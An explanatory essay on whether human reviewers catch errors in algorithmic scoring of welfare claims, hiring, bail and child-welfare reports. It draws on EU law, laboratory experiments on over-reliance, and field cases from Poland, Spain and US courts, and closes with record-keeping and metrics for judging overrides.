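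The European Commission's review of the AI Act offers similar evidence. Its staff sorted 3,791 incidents involving AI from January 2024 to May 2025, mostly taken from news coverage. In some, software flagged people on housing benefits for fraud, leading to needless investigations and violations of their rights. The Commission placed these cases under the high-risk rules. Its examples of incidents that Article 5 might cover involved identifying people by their faces and reading emotions at work. This is weak evidence about the law, since the staff had only brief summaries and may not have known which data the software used, but it suggests that social scoring was not the first thing they thought of.

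The protection for lawful evaluations can also look circular, because a score is less likely to be banned if a national law specifies the data it may use, and governments propose those laws. A government that wanted to score its citizens could try to pass a statute declaring their social media posts relevant to welfare fraud. The statute would have to comply with EU law, including the rights to privacy and equal treatment, but someone might have to take a case to the EU's highest court to show that it did not.

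Other critics worry mainly that the ban's scope is unclear. The Act does not define "unrelated" or "disproportionate", and the European Commission's examples leave doubt about what they mean. The Commission treats a jobseeker's chronic illness as having no apparent connection with employment support, yet an adviser could reasonably want to know which jobs a sick person can do. Authorities that score refugees on their behaviour in a camp may break the ban if they are predicting who will abscond, but they are allowed to use that behaviour to decide who is resettled or gets work. The distinction may rest on the surveillance or on the benefit to the refugee.

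To judge proportionality, the Commission tells authorities to consider all the circumstances, including general ethical principles and social justice. Two officials could do this honestly and reach different conclusions. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's highest court can give a final interpretation. One city might therefore drop a lawful check on declared income out of caution, while another might keep using a banned score until someone challenged it.

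Both criticisms can be right, since an unclear rule may have little effect when authorities also interpret it narrowly. Genicot nevertheless considers the loose wording an advantage. A precise list of forbidden data would be easy to evade. If the Act banned only the use of nationality, a contractor could use the language in which a claimant filled in the form, and the model would flag many of the same families. The word "unrelated" lets a court consider how the data relate to the claim, whatever they are called.

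He also values the ban because it has no exceptions. Article 22 of the GDPR allows exceptions for contracts, laws and explicit consent, but nobody can consent to social scoring that meets the three conditions. The ban also gives people a strict right, while the high-risk rules largely leave providers and deployers to identify and reduce risks themselves. He thinks lawyers could use the ban against common scoring methods that nobody now calls social scoring, including single-purpose scores with excessive consequences.

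The guidelines match Genicot's reading on several points, such as scores from outside organisations, but this is not independent support. He sent a draft of his article to the Commission team writing them, and he notes that some of his statements went directly into the text. The courts have not yet ruled on his reading, and they can't until someone like Nadia finds out that a score exists and brings a case.

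## Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes? Evidence from experiments

The European ban on social scoring leaves most fraud scores lawful, so people like Nadia still depend on officials to catch the software's mistakes. Suppose her agency buys a slightly better model. Of 10,000 claims, 200 are fraudulent. The model flags 600 claims, of which 150 are fraudulent and 450 are honest.

| What the reviewer does | Honest people still accused | Cheats still accused |
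|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 450 | 150 |
| Clears 70% of false flags and 10% of true ones | 135 | 135 |
| Clears 10% of both | 405 | 135 |
| Clears 70% of both | 135 | 45 |

A reviewer who clears 70% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones spares 315 honest people, but half of the people still flagged are innocent. If she clears only 10% of each, three in four of those still flagged are innocent, the same proportion as with no review. Reviewers don't find the 50 cheats the software missed, because they receive only the flagged files.

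The reviewer who clears 70% of both kinds of flag accuses as few honest people as the careful reviewer, but she also clears 105 cheats. A test of human review therefore has to measure both how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance.

### Hiring and lending professionals

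One of the largest tests on professionals comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues examined whether people who choose job applicants and borrowers would correct an AI system that discriminates.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for doing a job. Each also invested borrowed tokens that tripled in value and then decided how many to give back, which stood in for repaying a loan. They then trained AI models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models left out both characteristics.

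In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided without AI, a third saw the fair AI's grades and a third saw the generic AI's. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

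The professionals followed the fair and the discriminatory AI equally often, but they followed neither very much, so this was not blind obedience. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always taking the AI's advice. The groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

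Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove people's existing nationality bias. Participants acted on their own stated preferences about as much with an AI as without one.

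In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and would put the company's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, and no longer relying on individual reviewers alone.

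Participants in the experiment saw only a short list of facts about each applicant, nearly all of which the AI also had, and they could not telephone anyone to learn more. They therefore lacked what made Daniel useful to Nadia. The results apply best to officials like Eva on a busy day, who have only the information on the screen.

### Can people tell when a score is wrong?

Reviewers can rely on good advice and reject bad advice only if they can tell one from the other. Ben Green, who wrote the study of 41 oversight policies, and the computer scientist Yiling Chen had tested this earlier in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They recruited members of the American public online in 2019. Of these, 1,156 estimated the chance that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default.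 Each participant judged 40 real cases whose outcomes the researchers knew.

The researchers scored each estimate by squaring its distance from what happened and subtracting the result from 1. If someone gives a borrower a 30% chance of default and he repays, the distance is 0.3, its square is 0.09 and the score is 0.91. A perfect estimate scores 1, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.75.

| What participants saw | Defendants | Borrowers |
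|---|---|---|
| The case only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| The case and the software's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The case, then the prediction after a first estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The case and the prediction, then the real outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Software alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Seeing the software's prediction improved people's estimates, but in every version of the experiment the software alone did better than people who had seen its prediction. The prediction closed a little under half of the gap between unaided people and the software when they assessed defendants, and about two thirds when they assessed borrowers.

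Participants were poor judges of their own accuracy and the software's. More confident people were no more accurate, and in two of the lending groups they were less accurate. Participants' opinions of the software did not reliably match the quality of the predictions they had seen. Only one of ten groups relied on the software more when its predictions were better, and three of the groups judging defendants relied on it less. An experiment by Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), similarly found that people monitoring the software were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations.

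Green and Chen also found that the software's higher risk ratings influenced participants more when the defendant was Black. When the software rated a Black defendant as riskier than people usually did, participants who saw the plain prediction moved about halfway towards it. For white defendants, they moved only 12% of the way. The model did not use race, but participants knew each defendant's race.

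A later experiment found a problem that remains even when the score is right. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) separated people's estimates of risk from the decisions they based on them. In the study, 2,140 members of the public decided online whether to release defendants or to grant government loans for home improvements. Seeing a risk score made their predictions more accurate. But it also made those deciding on loans more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which cut government aid by 8.3%. Among those deciding on defendants, it made detention rise more steeply with perceived risk, and the racial disparity in detention grew by 1.9%.

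In Nadia's office, Eva might believe that a claimant has a 20% chance of cheating, whether or not she sees the software's score. She might still pay the claim and monitor it if she saw no score, but refuse it if she saw one. The agency would then have become stricter without anyone deciding that it should, even though the software had made no mistake for her to catch.

None of the participants in these two experiments was a judge or a loan officer. Green and Chen reply that studies have found many of the same biases in judges and finance professionals. That supports the online trials Green recommends to agencies, but the 8.3% figure is not a forecast for any particular lending office.

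### Advice that fits a stereotype

Public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands on decisions about teachers. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Automation bias would have led participants to follow the algorithm more readily than the expert.

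Participants did not do so in either the first experiment, which had 605 participants, or the second, which had 904. The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This is selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches one's beliefs or stereotypes. The effect was about as strong for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

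The third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, found neither tendency. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had wrongly treated many families as fraudsters. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which seems plausible. The civil servants may also have guessed the purpose of a survey about ethnicity and algorithms, and it's hard to know whether they would be as careful with ordinary case files.

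### When a person improves on the software

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. If test scores typically spread by 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that one group's average is 2.3 points below the other's.

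| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people did better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI did better alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the two together did worse than whichever was better alone. Much depended on whether that was the person or the AI. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone 55% and the two together 69%, so adding people lowered the AI's accuracy. In a test of the same design using photographs of birds, AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

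This supports human review in Nadia's agency, where the software is wrong about three quarters of the people it flags and a reviewer with payslips can do much better. It also supports Huq's warning that review may add errors once the software is more accurate than the staff. But the experiments differed so widely that the average result is a poor guide to any one office. In most of them, the person and the AI each made a complete decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three gave people and AI separate parts of the task. Those three showed a gain over whichever of the two was better alone, but with so few results it could easily have been chance.

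### Language models as advisers

Most of the AI systems in that review gave a label or a number, whereas a language model can write a persuasive paragraph. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies, and had covered 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

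The loss looks larger than the 2024 figure of −0.23, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown. The new estimate also rests on only 171 results, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. The team checked its agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage. Even so, two almost entirely separate sets of experiments have produced the same pattern.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But they rejected the model's advice 36% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, and followed it 35% of the time when it was wrong and they had been right.

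When the model's answer came with a supporting citation, physicians accepted correct advice more often (77% of the time instead of 34%) but resisted incorrect advice much less often (35% instead of 92%). Suppose Eva would judge all 450 honest claimants correctly if left alone. If she resisted wrong advice 92% of the time, 36 of them would stay accused, but if she resisted it only 35% of the time, about 290 would. These percentages are rough, because the physicians gave only 736 answers and few involved a correct physician and a wrong model. They are still reason for concern about any agency's plan to have software write a well-referenced case for refusing each claim.

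*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also reports over-reliance. Participants who saw a model's two most likely answers to a question adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 29% of the time. Over-reliance did not appear when participants answered smaller questions that made up the main one, without seeing the model's answer.

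The work of court staff may be closer to that of a benefits office. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, and a court must check that the case meets a list of requirements before granting one. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that gave a recommendation on each requirement. Reviewers followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and people with the assistant generally did better than either people or the assistant alone. Checking one requirement at a time against the documents is a narrower job than deciding whether a claimant seems honest, which may be why the reviewers did well.

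Hiring experiments have produced mixed results. In an experiment called *No Thoughts Just AI*, people who screened job applicants without AI chose candidates of different races at equal rates. With recommendations from a racially biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, according to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026). The Joint Research Centre found that people followed AI recommendations far less often.

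Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined 58,765 real searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters could look at an AI system's suggestions before searching themselves. Lists that recruiters made alone were fairer between men and women than the AI's, and recruiters who looked at the suggestions and then searched produced the fairest lists. The portal hides candidates' names, photographs and gender, which probably helped. Recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, often by the type of job, so differences between jobs may explain part of the gap in fairness.

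Lee and colleagues had a stronger design, though their software produced a score rather than text. They worked with a selective American university that gave admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. The researchers built two equally accurate models that disagreed about more than 70% of applicants, and for each of 19,545 applications they randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. Applicants were hardly more likely to get in when officers saw the higher of their two scores.

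The officers were making real decisions, and they had essays and recommendation letters to read. No score admitted or rejected anyone automatically, so chance effects of how the model was built did little harm. This doesn't show that the officers caught mistakes, because college admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, and officers who ignored every score would have produced the same result.

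So language models have not overturned the older findings. Their advice raises people's average accuracy, often considerably, but their wrong advice is more persuasive when it comes with evidence.

### What researchers have tried

Deciding before seeing the score was the most successful change in Green and Chen's first experiment, but it barely improved accuracy. The accuracy of risk estimates rose from 0.774 to 0.782 for defendants and from 0.802 to 0.813 for borrowers (standardised effects of 0.03 and 0.05). The effect on racial bias was much larger. The gap in how far the software raised estimates for Black and white defendants shrank by about 80%. For Nadia's agency, that would be a better reason to hide the score at first than any gain in accuracy.

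When participants assessed defendants, about two thirds of their total improvement over unaided people came before they had seen the prediction for the case. Working with the software seems to have trained them. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) raises the concern that people who learn from an algorithm may also absorb its biases. After Eva has seen scores for a year, her first impression of a claimant with irregular pay may no longer be independent of the model, even if she writes it down before the score appears.

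In the same paper, some people got advice only when the algorithm's estimate was likely to be better than their own. They made more accurate predictions than people who got advice every time, and paid more attention to the advice. An agency could copy this only if it knew fairly well where its staff were weak.

Explanations have a mixed record. They did not improve accuracy in Green and Chen's experiment, and they made no significant difference across the experiments in the 2024 review. The 2026 update found that people gained more from AI when its output came with an explanation, but the experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in other ways. In *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter (2023) describes an experiment he ran with Biermann and Horton that may partly account for the disappointing results. A simple explanation helped more people notice that an algorithm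 was biased, but their decisions did not improve on average, perhaps because people can know that a score is wrong without being able to work out the right answer.

Software can show a confidence figure with each result. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which these figures helped people spot unreliable advice and reduced over-reliance. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that they had no significant effect on overall performance. Both findings can be true, because if the figures make Eva more sceptical of every flag, she will clear more honest people but also more cheats, and her total number of errors may hardly change.

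Experiments disagree about whether feedback helps reviewers. Green and Chen's volunteers were less accurate when they were shown the real outcome after each case, with a standardised effect of 0.08 to 0.09. A defendant either returns to court or doesn't, and after the first case many people began to answer 0% or 100%, although a sensible estimate might have been 30%. In the experiment Walter describes, feedback on past decisions improved both people's choices and their ability to detect bias. He expects feedback to work best where the task, the software and the staff stay the same. Giving reviewers figures that cover many cases might keep them from overreacting to one. An agency could tell Eva each quarter how many of her refusals were overturned on appeal, though it would also need to check some that nobody appealed.

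None of these experiments measured whether planting errors, as the EDPS recommends, makes reviewers more careful, although every experiment with known answers resembles a test with planted errors.

### Why the results clash

Some of the disagreement comes from the information people had available. The admissions officers had a thick file and barely reacted to the score, while a citation strongly swayed the physicians, who often had no quick way to check it. Effort also matters. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI than with a good one, apparently because the good one let them stop paying attention.

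The findings also conflict partly because of how reliance is measured. A single figure for how often people follow advice mixes over-reliance with under-reliance, and the physicians often showed both. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias on average in one experiment, but participants still treated a minority teacher worse.

Neither tendency protects people against a biased model. Suppose Nadia's agency has equal numbers of claimants with shift work and with regular hours, and its 450 false flags fall on 300 shift workers and 150 others. If Eva over-relies on the software and clears 10% of each group, 270 shift workers and 135 others remain falsely accused. If she is sceptical and clears 70% of each, the figures fall to 90 and 45, but shift workers are still twice as likely to face a false accusation. If she doubts the software mainly when it flags people with regular hours, and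 clears 50% of the shift workers and 80% of the others, 150 shift workers and 30 others remain accused. Her own judgment has then raised the disparity from two to one to five to one.

### What a short task leaves out

Participants in these experiments judged 12 pairs of applicants or 40 defendants. A benefits official may review that many files every week for years, long enough to become either bored with the software or good at spotting its faults. Officials also have colleagues, targets and a manager. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews expected to follow their employer's guidelines, and an online task can't reproduce the consequences of overriding the system too often.

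It isn't clear which way this biases the results. Real officials know more than volunteers and have more reason to care, and in the 2026 update, people recruited from online task platforms gained less from AI than other participants did. But volunteers also had no backlog. Finding new facts is the most useful thing a reviewer like Daniel does, and most experiments could not measure it because they gave volunteers no way to do it.

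Researchers also favour tasks with a right answer, so their results say little about decisions such as whether a family faces exceptional hardship.

Officials also face different incentives from volunteers in experiments. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* points out that judges and lenders usually find out only about their lenient mistakes. As in the bail study, nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done. In a benefits office, a later audit may trace a cheat's approval to Eva, but she may never hear again of an honest person she refused. Green and Chen paid their volunteers up to five cents for each estimate and deducted as much for being too harsh as for being too lenient.

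## What officials do with scores in working systems

Researchers have also studied officials who use scores in their everyday work, including Polish job centre clerks, Spanish police, child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania and American judges. Outside a laboratory, researchers often cannot tell which scores were wrong, so it is hard to judge whether an official was right to depart from one.

### Poland's three profiles

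From 2014 to 2019, Poland sorted jobseekers into three groups called profiles. People in profile I, who seemed close to finding work, could use job placement and a few other services. Those in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs, but could lose all their entitlements if they didn't cooperate. Profile III was for people with the most serious difficulties, and job centres had little to offer them.

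The software took eight facts, such as age and education, from the person's record. A clerk then interviewed the person and supplied 16 more by choosing from fixed lists of answers. The software gave each answer up to 8 points, with more for people who seemed harder to employ, and used the weighted totals to recommend a profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (2025) that the ministry's handbook treated willingness to work without a contract as a sign of a good attitude, although Polish law requires a written contract.

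Clerks could accept or change the recommended profile, but had to give reasons only if they changed it. They changed fewer than 4% of profiles over the life of the scheme. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives an early figure of just under 1%, and explains that most clerks lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

Despite the low figure, 44% of job centres in an official evaluation called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that clerks who were critical of the algorithm rarely corrected it openly, but some clerks got the profile they wanted by changing the answers they entered. For example, a clerk might expect a single mother who wants a training course to be placed in profile III. If he picks a more favourable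 answer from the list, the computer recommends profile II and he accepts it. The statistics then record that he agreed with the computer, and he doesn't have to justify the choice.

In some offices, the computer in effect made the decision, while in others its result was one part of a wider assessment. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that research has concentrated on reviewers' mental limits and neglected their surroundings. It traces the clerks' behaviour to policy, office organisation, professional standards and the technology.

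It is hard to say whether the clerks' changes helped, because the profiles did not measure anything a clerk could check. The ministry tuned the formula so that about 20% of people would fall into profile I, 60% into profile II and 20% into profile III, and later quietly moved the target to 15%, 70% and 15%. It did no statistical analysis of what unemployed people needed. It estimated that the later change affected the profiles of more than a tenth of Poland's unemployed. A clerk who disagreed with a profile might therefore have been disagreeing with how the ministry had divided its budget.

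The ministry kept the formula secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, won access to it in court. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme on the narrower ground that a ministerial regulation had specified which personal data to use, when only a statute could do so. Campaigners, auditors and judges brought about the government's abolition of profiling the following year. Clerks had been able to correct individual profiles, but their corrections did not change the formula.

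### Spain's VioGén

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers questions about the case, such as whether the man has shown controlling behaviour, and the software returns a risk level. The officer can change the level, and the final level determines what protection the woman receives.

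According to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, officers keep the risk level VioGén assigns automatically in 95% of cases. They raise it in only 5% of cases, and less often when they feel overworked, according to findings from the audit in the AI Incident Database. Eticas, which audits algorithms, had offered the Spanish government a free, confidential audit from inside. When nothing came of the offer, it studied the system from outside with a foundation that supports survivors. Of the women it interviewed, 80% reported problems with VioGén and only 35% knew their risk level, though the sample was not representative.

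Lobna Hemid reported her husband to the police in Madrid in 2022, and the VioGén software rated her as low risk. The police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Her husband left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* mentions a series of killings in cases rated low risk, and officers who relied blindly on the rating.

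These deaths don't establish how often the ratings are wrong. About 600,000 cases had gone through VioGén by January 2020, and killings are rare. If the software had rated 300,000 women low risk and 30 of them were killed, that would be one in 10,000, and even a much better system might miss some of them. The Star also credits VioGén with reducing repeat attacks overall.

The cases in which officers raised the level would be a better guide to what their judgment adds. If those women suffered more new attacks than other women with the same original rating, the officers had probably noticed a danger that the software missed. Fewer new attacks would be harder to interpret, because a higher level brings more protection, and if that protection prevented an attack, the officer's change would look unnecessary.

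### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A fault in the child-welfare software used by Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see what staff do when scores are known to be wrong. In August 2016, call screeners on the county's child-welfare hotline began to see a score from 1 to 20 for most reports. The software uses county records to estimate how likely the children are to be reported again or removed from home. The screener listens to the caller, can look up the same records, and decides whether to send an investigator. If the score for risk of removal reaches 18, the software marks the investigation as "mandatory", though the screener can still close the report with a supervisor's approval.

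For some time after the launch, faulty database queries returned zeros where families had a history, so some displayed scores were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners saw and the decisions they made up to the end of 2017.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
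| Marked mandatory on the screen | 66% |
| Marked mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Other reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

The screeners overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory flags, compared with 34% of all mandatory flags. They coped better with scores that were too low than with scores that were too high, which they clearly discounted only at the top of the scale. When the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, they sent an investigator about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators offered services to more than half of the families with underestimated scores and to 15% of the others, so the screeners had evidently picked out families who needed attention.

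The screeners may not have realised that the software was faulty. Someone who hears a worrying call and reads the family's correct history will send an investigator whether the screen displays 12 or 19. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the original records mattered a great deal, and that it probably helped that these screeners had learned the job before the software arrived. They leave open whether people hired later would do as well. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. Reasons might have exposed the missing history, or they might have persuaded busy staff not to check the records themselves.

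An "error" in this study is a difference between the displayed score and the one the software should have calculated. Even a correctly calculated score can be a poor guide to a particular family, and the study could not test how often screeners caught that kind of mistake. Most of the miscalculations were also small. Still, the screeners were trained staff making real decisions, and they did not simply follow the displayed score.

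### Judges who depart from risk scores

Judges, too, can ignore the scores they receive. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, with a recommendation to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. The scores still affected sentencing. Offenders who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

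Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the overall use of jail and prison did not change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges departed from the recommendations for young offenders, who tend to have high scores because they are more likely to reoffend. Courts have traditionally punished young offenders less because they seem less to blame. If judges had followed every recommendation, young offenders' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders, but it rose by only 4. Counting all those departures as mistakes would mean judging the courts only by how well they predicted crime, when sentencing has other purposes too.

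At bail hearings in Kentucky, the state's recommendation influenced judges separately from the risk score. Judges could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the state began to recommend that they not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk, but the method of calculating risk stayed the same. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation alone made judges 30% to 40% more likely to release defendants close to the high-risk threshold without money bail. Judges also became more lenient to people on minor charges with no risk factors, although the risk level can have added little to what judges knew about them.

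Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge can expect. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state advised the release. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright also found that the recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. In a 2019 paper on Kentucky, which De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, Albright attributed the wider gap partly to judges in whiter counties following the recommendations more often, and partly to judges overriding low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants.

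*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured whether individual overrides by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city were better than the software's advice. The Virginia and Kentucky studies did not measure this. By law, the judges could consider only whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, so their decisions could be tested against a single aim. They saw two risk scores, a recommendation to release or detain, and a report that included facts the software did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges. They generally decided before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

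The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release, 54% of recommendations to detain, and 18% of recommendations overall. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the software at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the software had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Like the New York bail study, this one used differences between judges with similar cases to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

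On average, letting judges override the software raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the software, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The better judges seem to have made better use of facts that the software lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

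### Information, time and blame

Requiring officials to justify overrides discourages them from overriding, but it doesn't fully explain why override rates differ between these systems. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close mandatory reports, yet they closed a third of them. Polish clerks only had to give a reason to change a profile, and they changed fewer than one in 25.

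The screeners had a live call and the family's full records, so they could form their own view. A Polish clerk also spoke to the person, but had to fit what he heard into fixed answers and could not see the formula. Overrides also had different consequences in the two jobs. The county investigated about as many reports as its staff could handle, so closing a weak report freed an investigator for another family. A clerk who changed a profile got no similar benefit, had to write an explanation, and risked a dispute with his supervisor. This may help explain the gap, though nobody has tested it directly.

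More information is not enough for officials to decide well. The bail judges had facts that the software lacked, but most used them badly. Experience does not reliably help either, since the better and worse judges had spent similar numbers of years on the bench.

Officials who fear blame may use scores to support either lenient or harsh decisions. Virginia's second tool, for sex offenders, authorised judges to give longer sentences to those with high scores. Sentences for sex offenders nevertheless fell overall, and Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected lenient judges from political attack. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges in the mid-Atlantic city who faced re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates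 of missed court dates and new arrests barely changed, so public scrutiny made judges follow the tool more often but did not improve their decisions.

Nadia's agency could use the Kentucky result. Eva's screen displays "high risk, refuse", which is a recommendation as well as a prediction. If it displayed "65, check the payslips", she would have the same score, but a refusal would be her own decision and she could no longer say that the system had advised it.

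### What an override rate can hide

An agency can easily count how often its officials override the software, and it may present that rate as evidence of good oversight. But the rate means little without knowing how often the software is wrong. An override rate of 1% could come from careful officials using an excellent score or from officials who hardly ever check it. The judges who made better decisions than the software and those who made worse ones overrode it at similar rates, so a court administrator could not have used those rates alone to distinguish the two groups.

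Two other figures are more useful: the share of overrides that turn out to be right and the share of the software's known errors that officials overrode. Suppose three offices each receive 1,000 recommendations to pay or refuse a claim.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 300 | 300 |
| Overrides | 10 | 10 | 400 |
| Overrides that were right | 9 | 3 | 240 |
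| **Share of overrides that were right** | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| **Share of errors overridden** | 90% | 1% | 80% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 2 | 304 | 220 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but A's officials find nearly every error and B's add more errors than they remove. Office C's officials prevent 80 wrong decisions, though their override rate of 40% might alarm a manager. When each decision is a yes or no, review reduces total errors only if more than half of the overrides are right.

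It is necessary to measure both the share of overrides that were correct and the share of errors that were overridden. An official who overrides only the most obvious mistake of the year does perfectly on the first measure and very poorly on the second. If she overrides everything, she catches every error but also reverses every correct recommendation.

The first measure also needs a comparison with chance. An official who overrides cases at random will be right about as often as the software is wrong, which is why 30% of B's overrides were right. The better model that Nadia's agency bought is wrong about 450 of the 600 people it flags. If Eva cleared 40 of them without opening a file, about 30 of her decisions would be right, and a manager who didn't know the model's error rate might mistake that 75% success rate for good judgment.

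The second measure is available for Allegheny, at 43% for mistaken mandatory flags, only because someone recalculated the scores. The published figures for Poland and Spain are overall override rates. The 5% rate for Spain's VioGén could arise whether officers recognise most or very few of the women in greater danger than the software estimates.

### The records an agency needs

To calculate either measure, an agency must keep the score and recommendation as the official saw them, along with the software version. If it stores only a corrected score, nobody can tell that the official saw a wrong one. It must also record the official's decision, the reasons for it, and every change to the data used for the score. Without the record of changes, a clerk who alters an answer to get a different result will appear to have accepted the computer's recommendation.

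The agency must then find out which decisions were right. Appeals reveal only the mistakes that people contest, so a better method is to recheck a random sample of cases, including those in which the official agreed with the software. The person rechecking them should not be able to see the score or the first decision.

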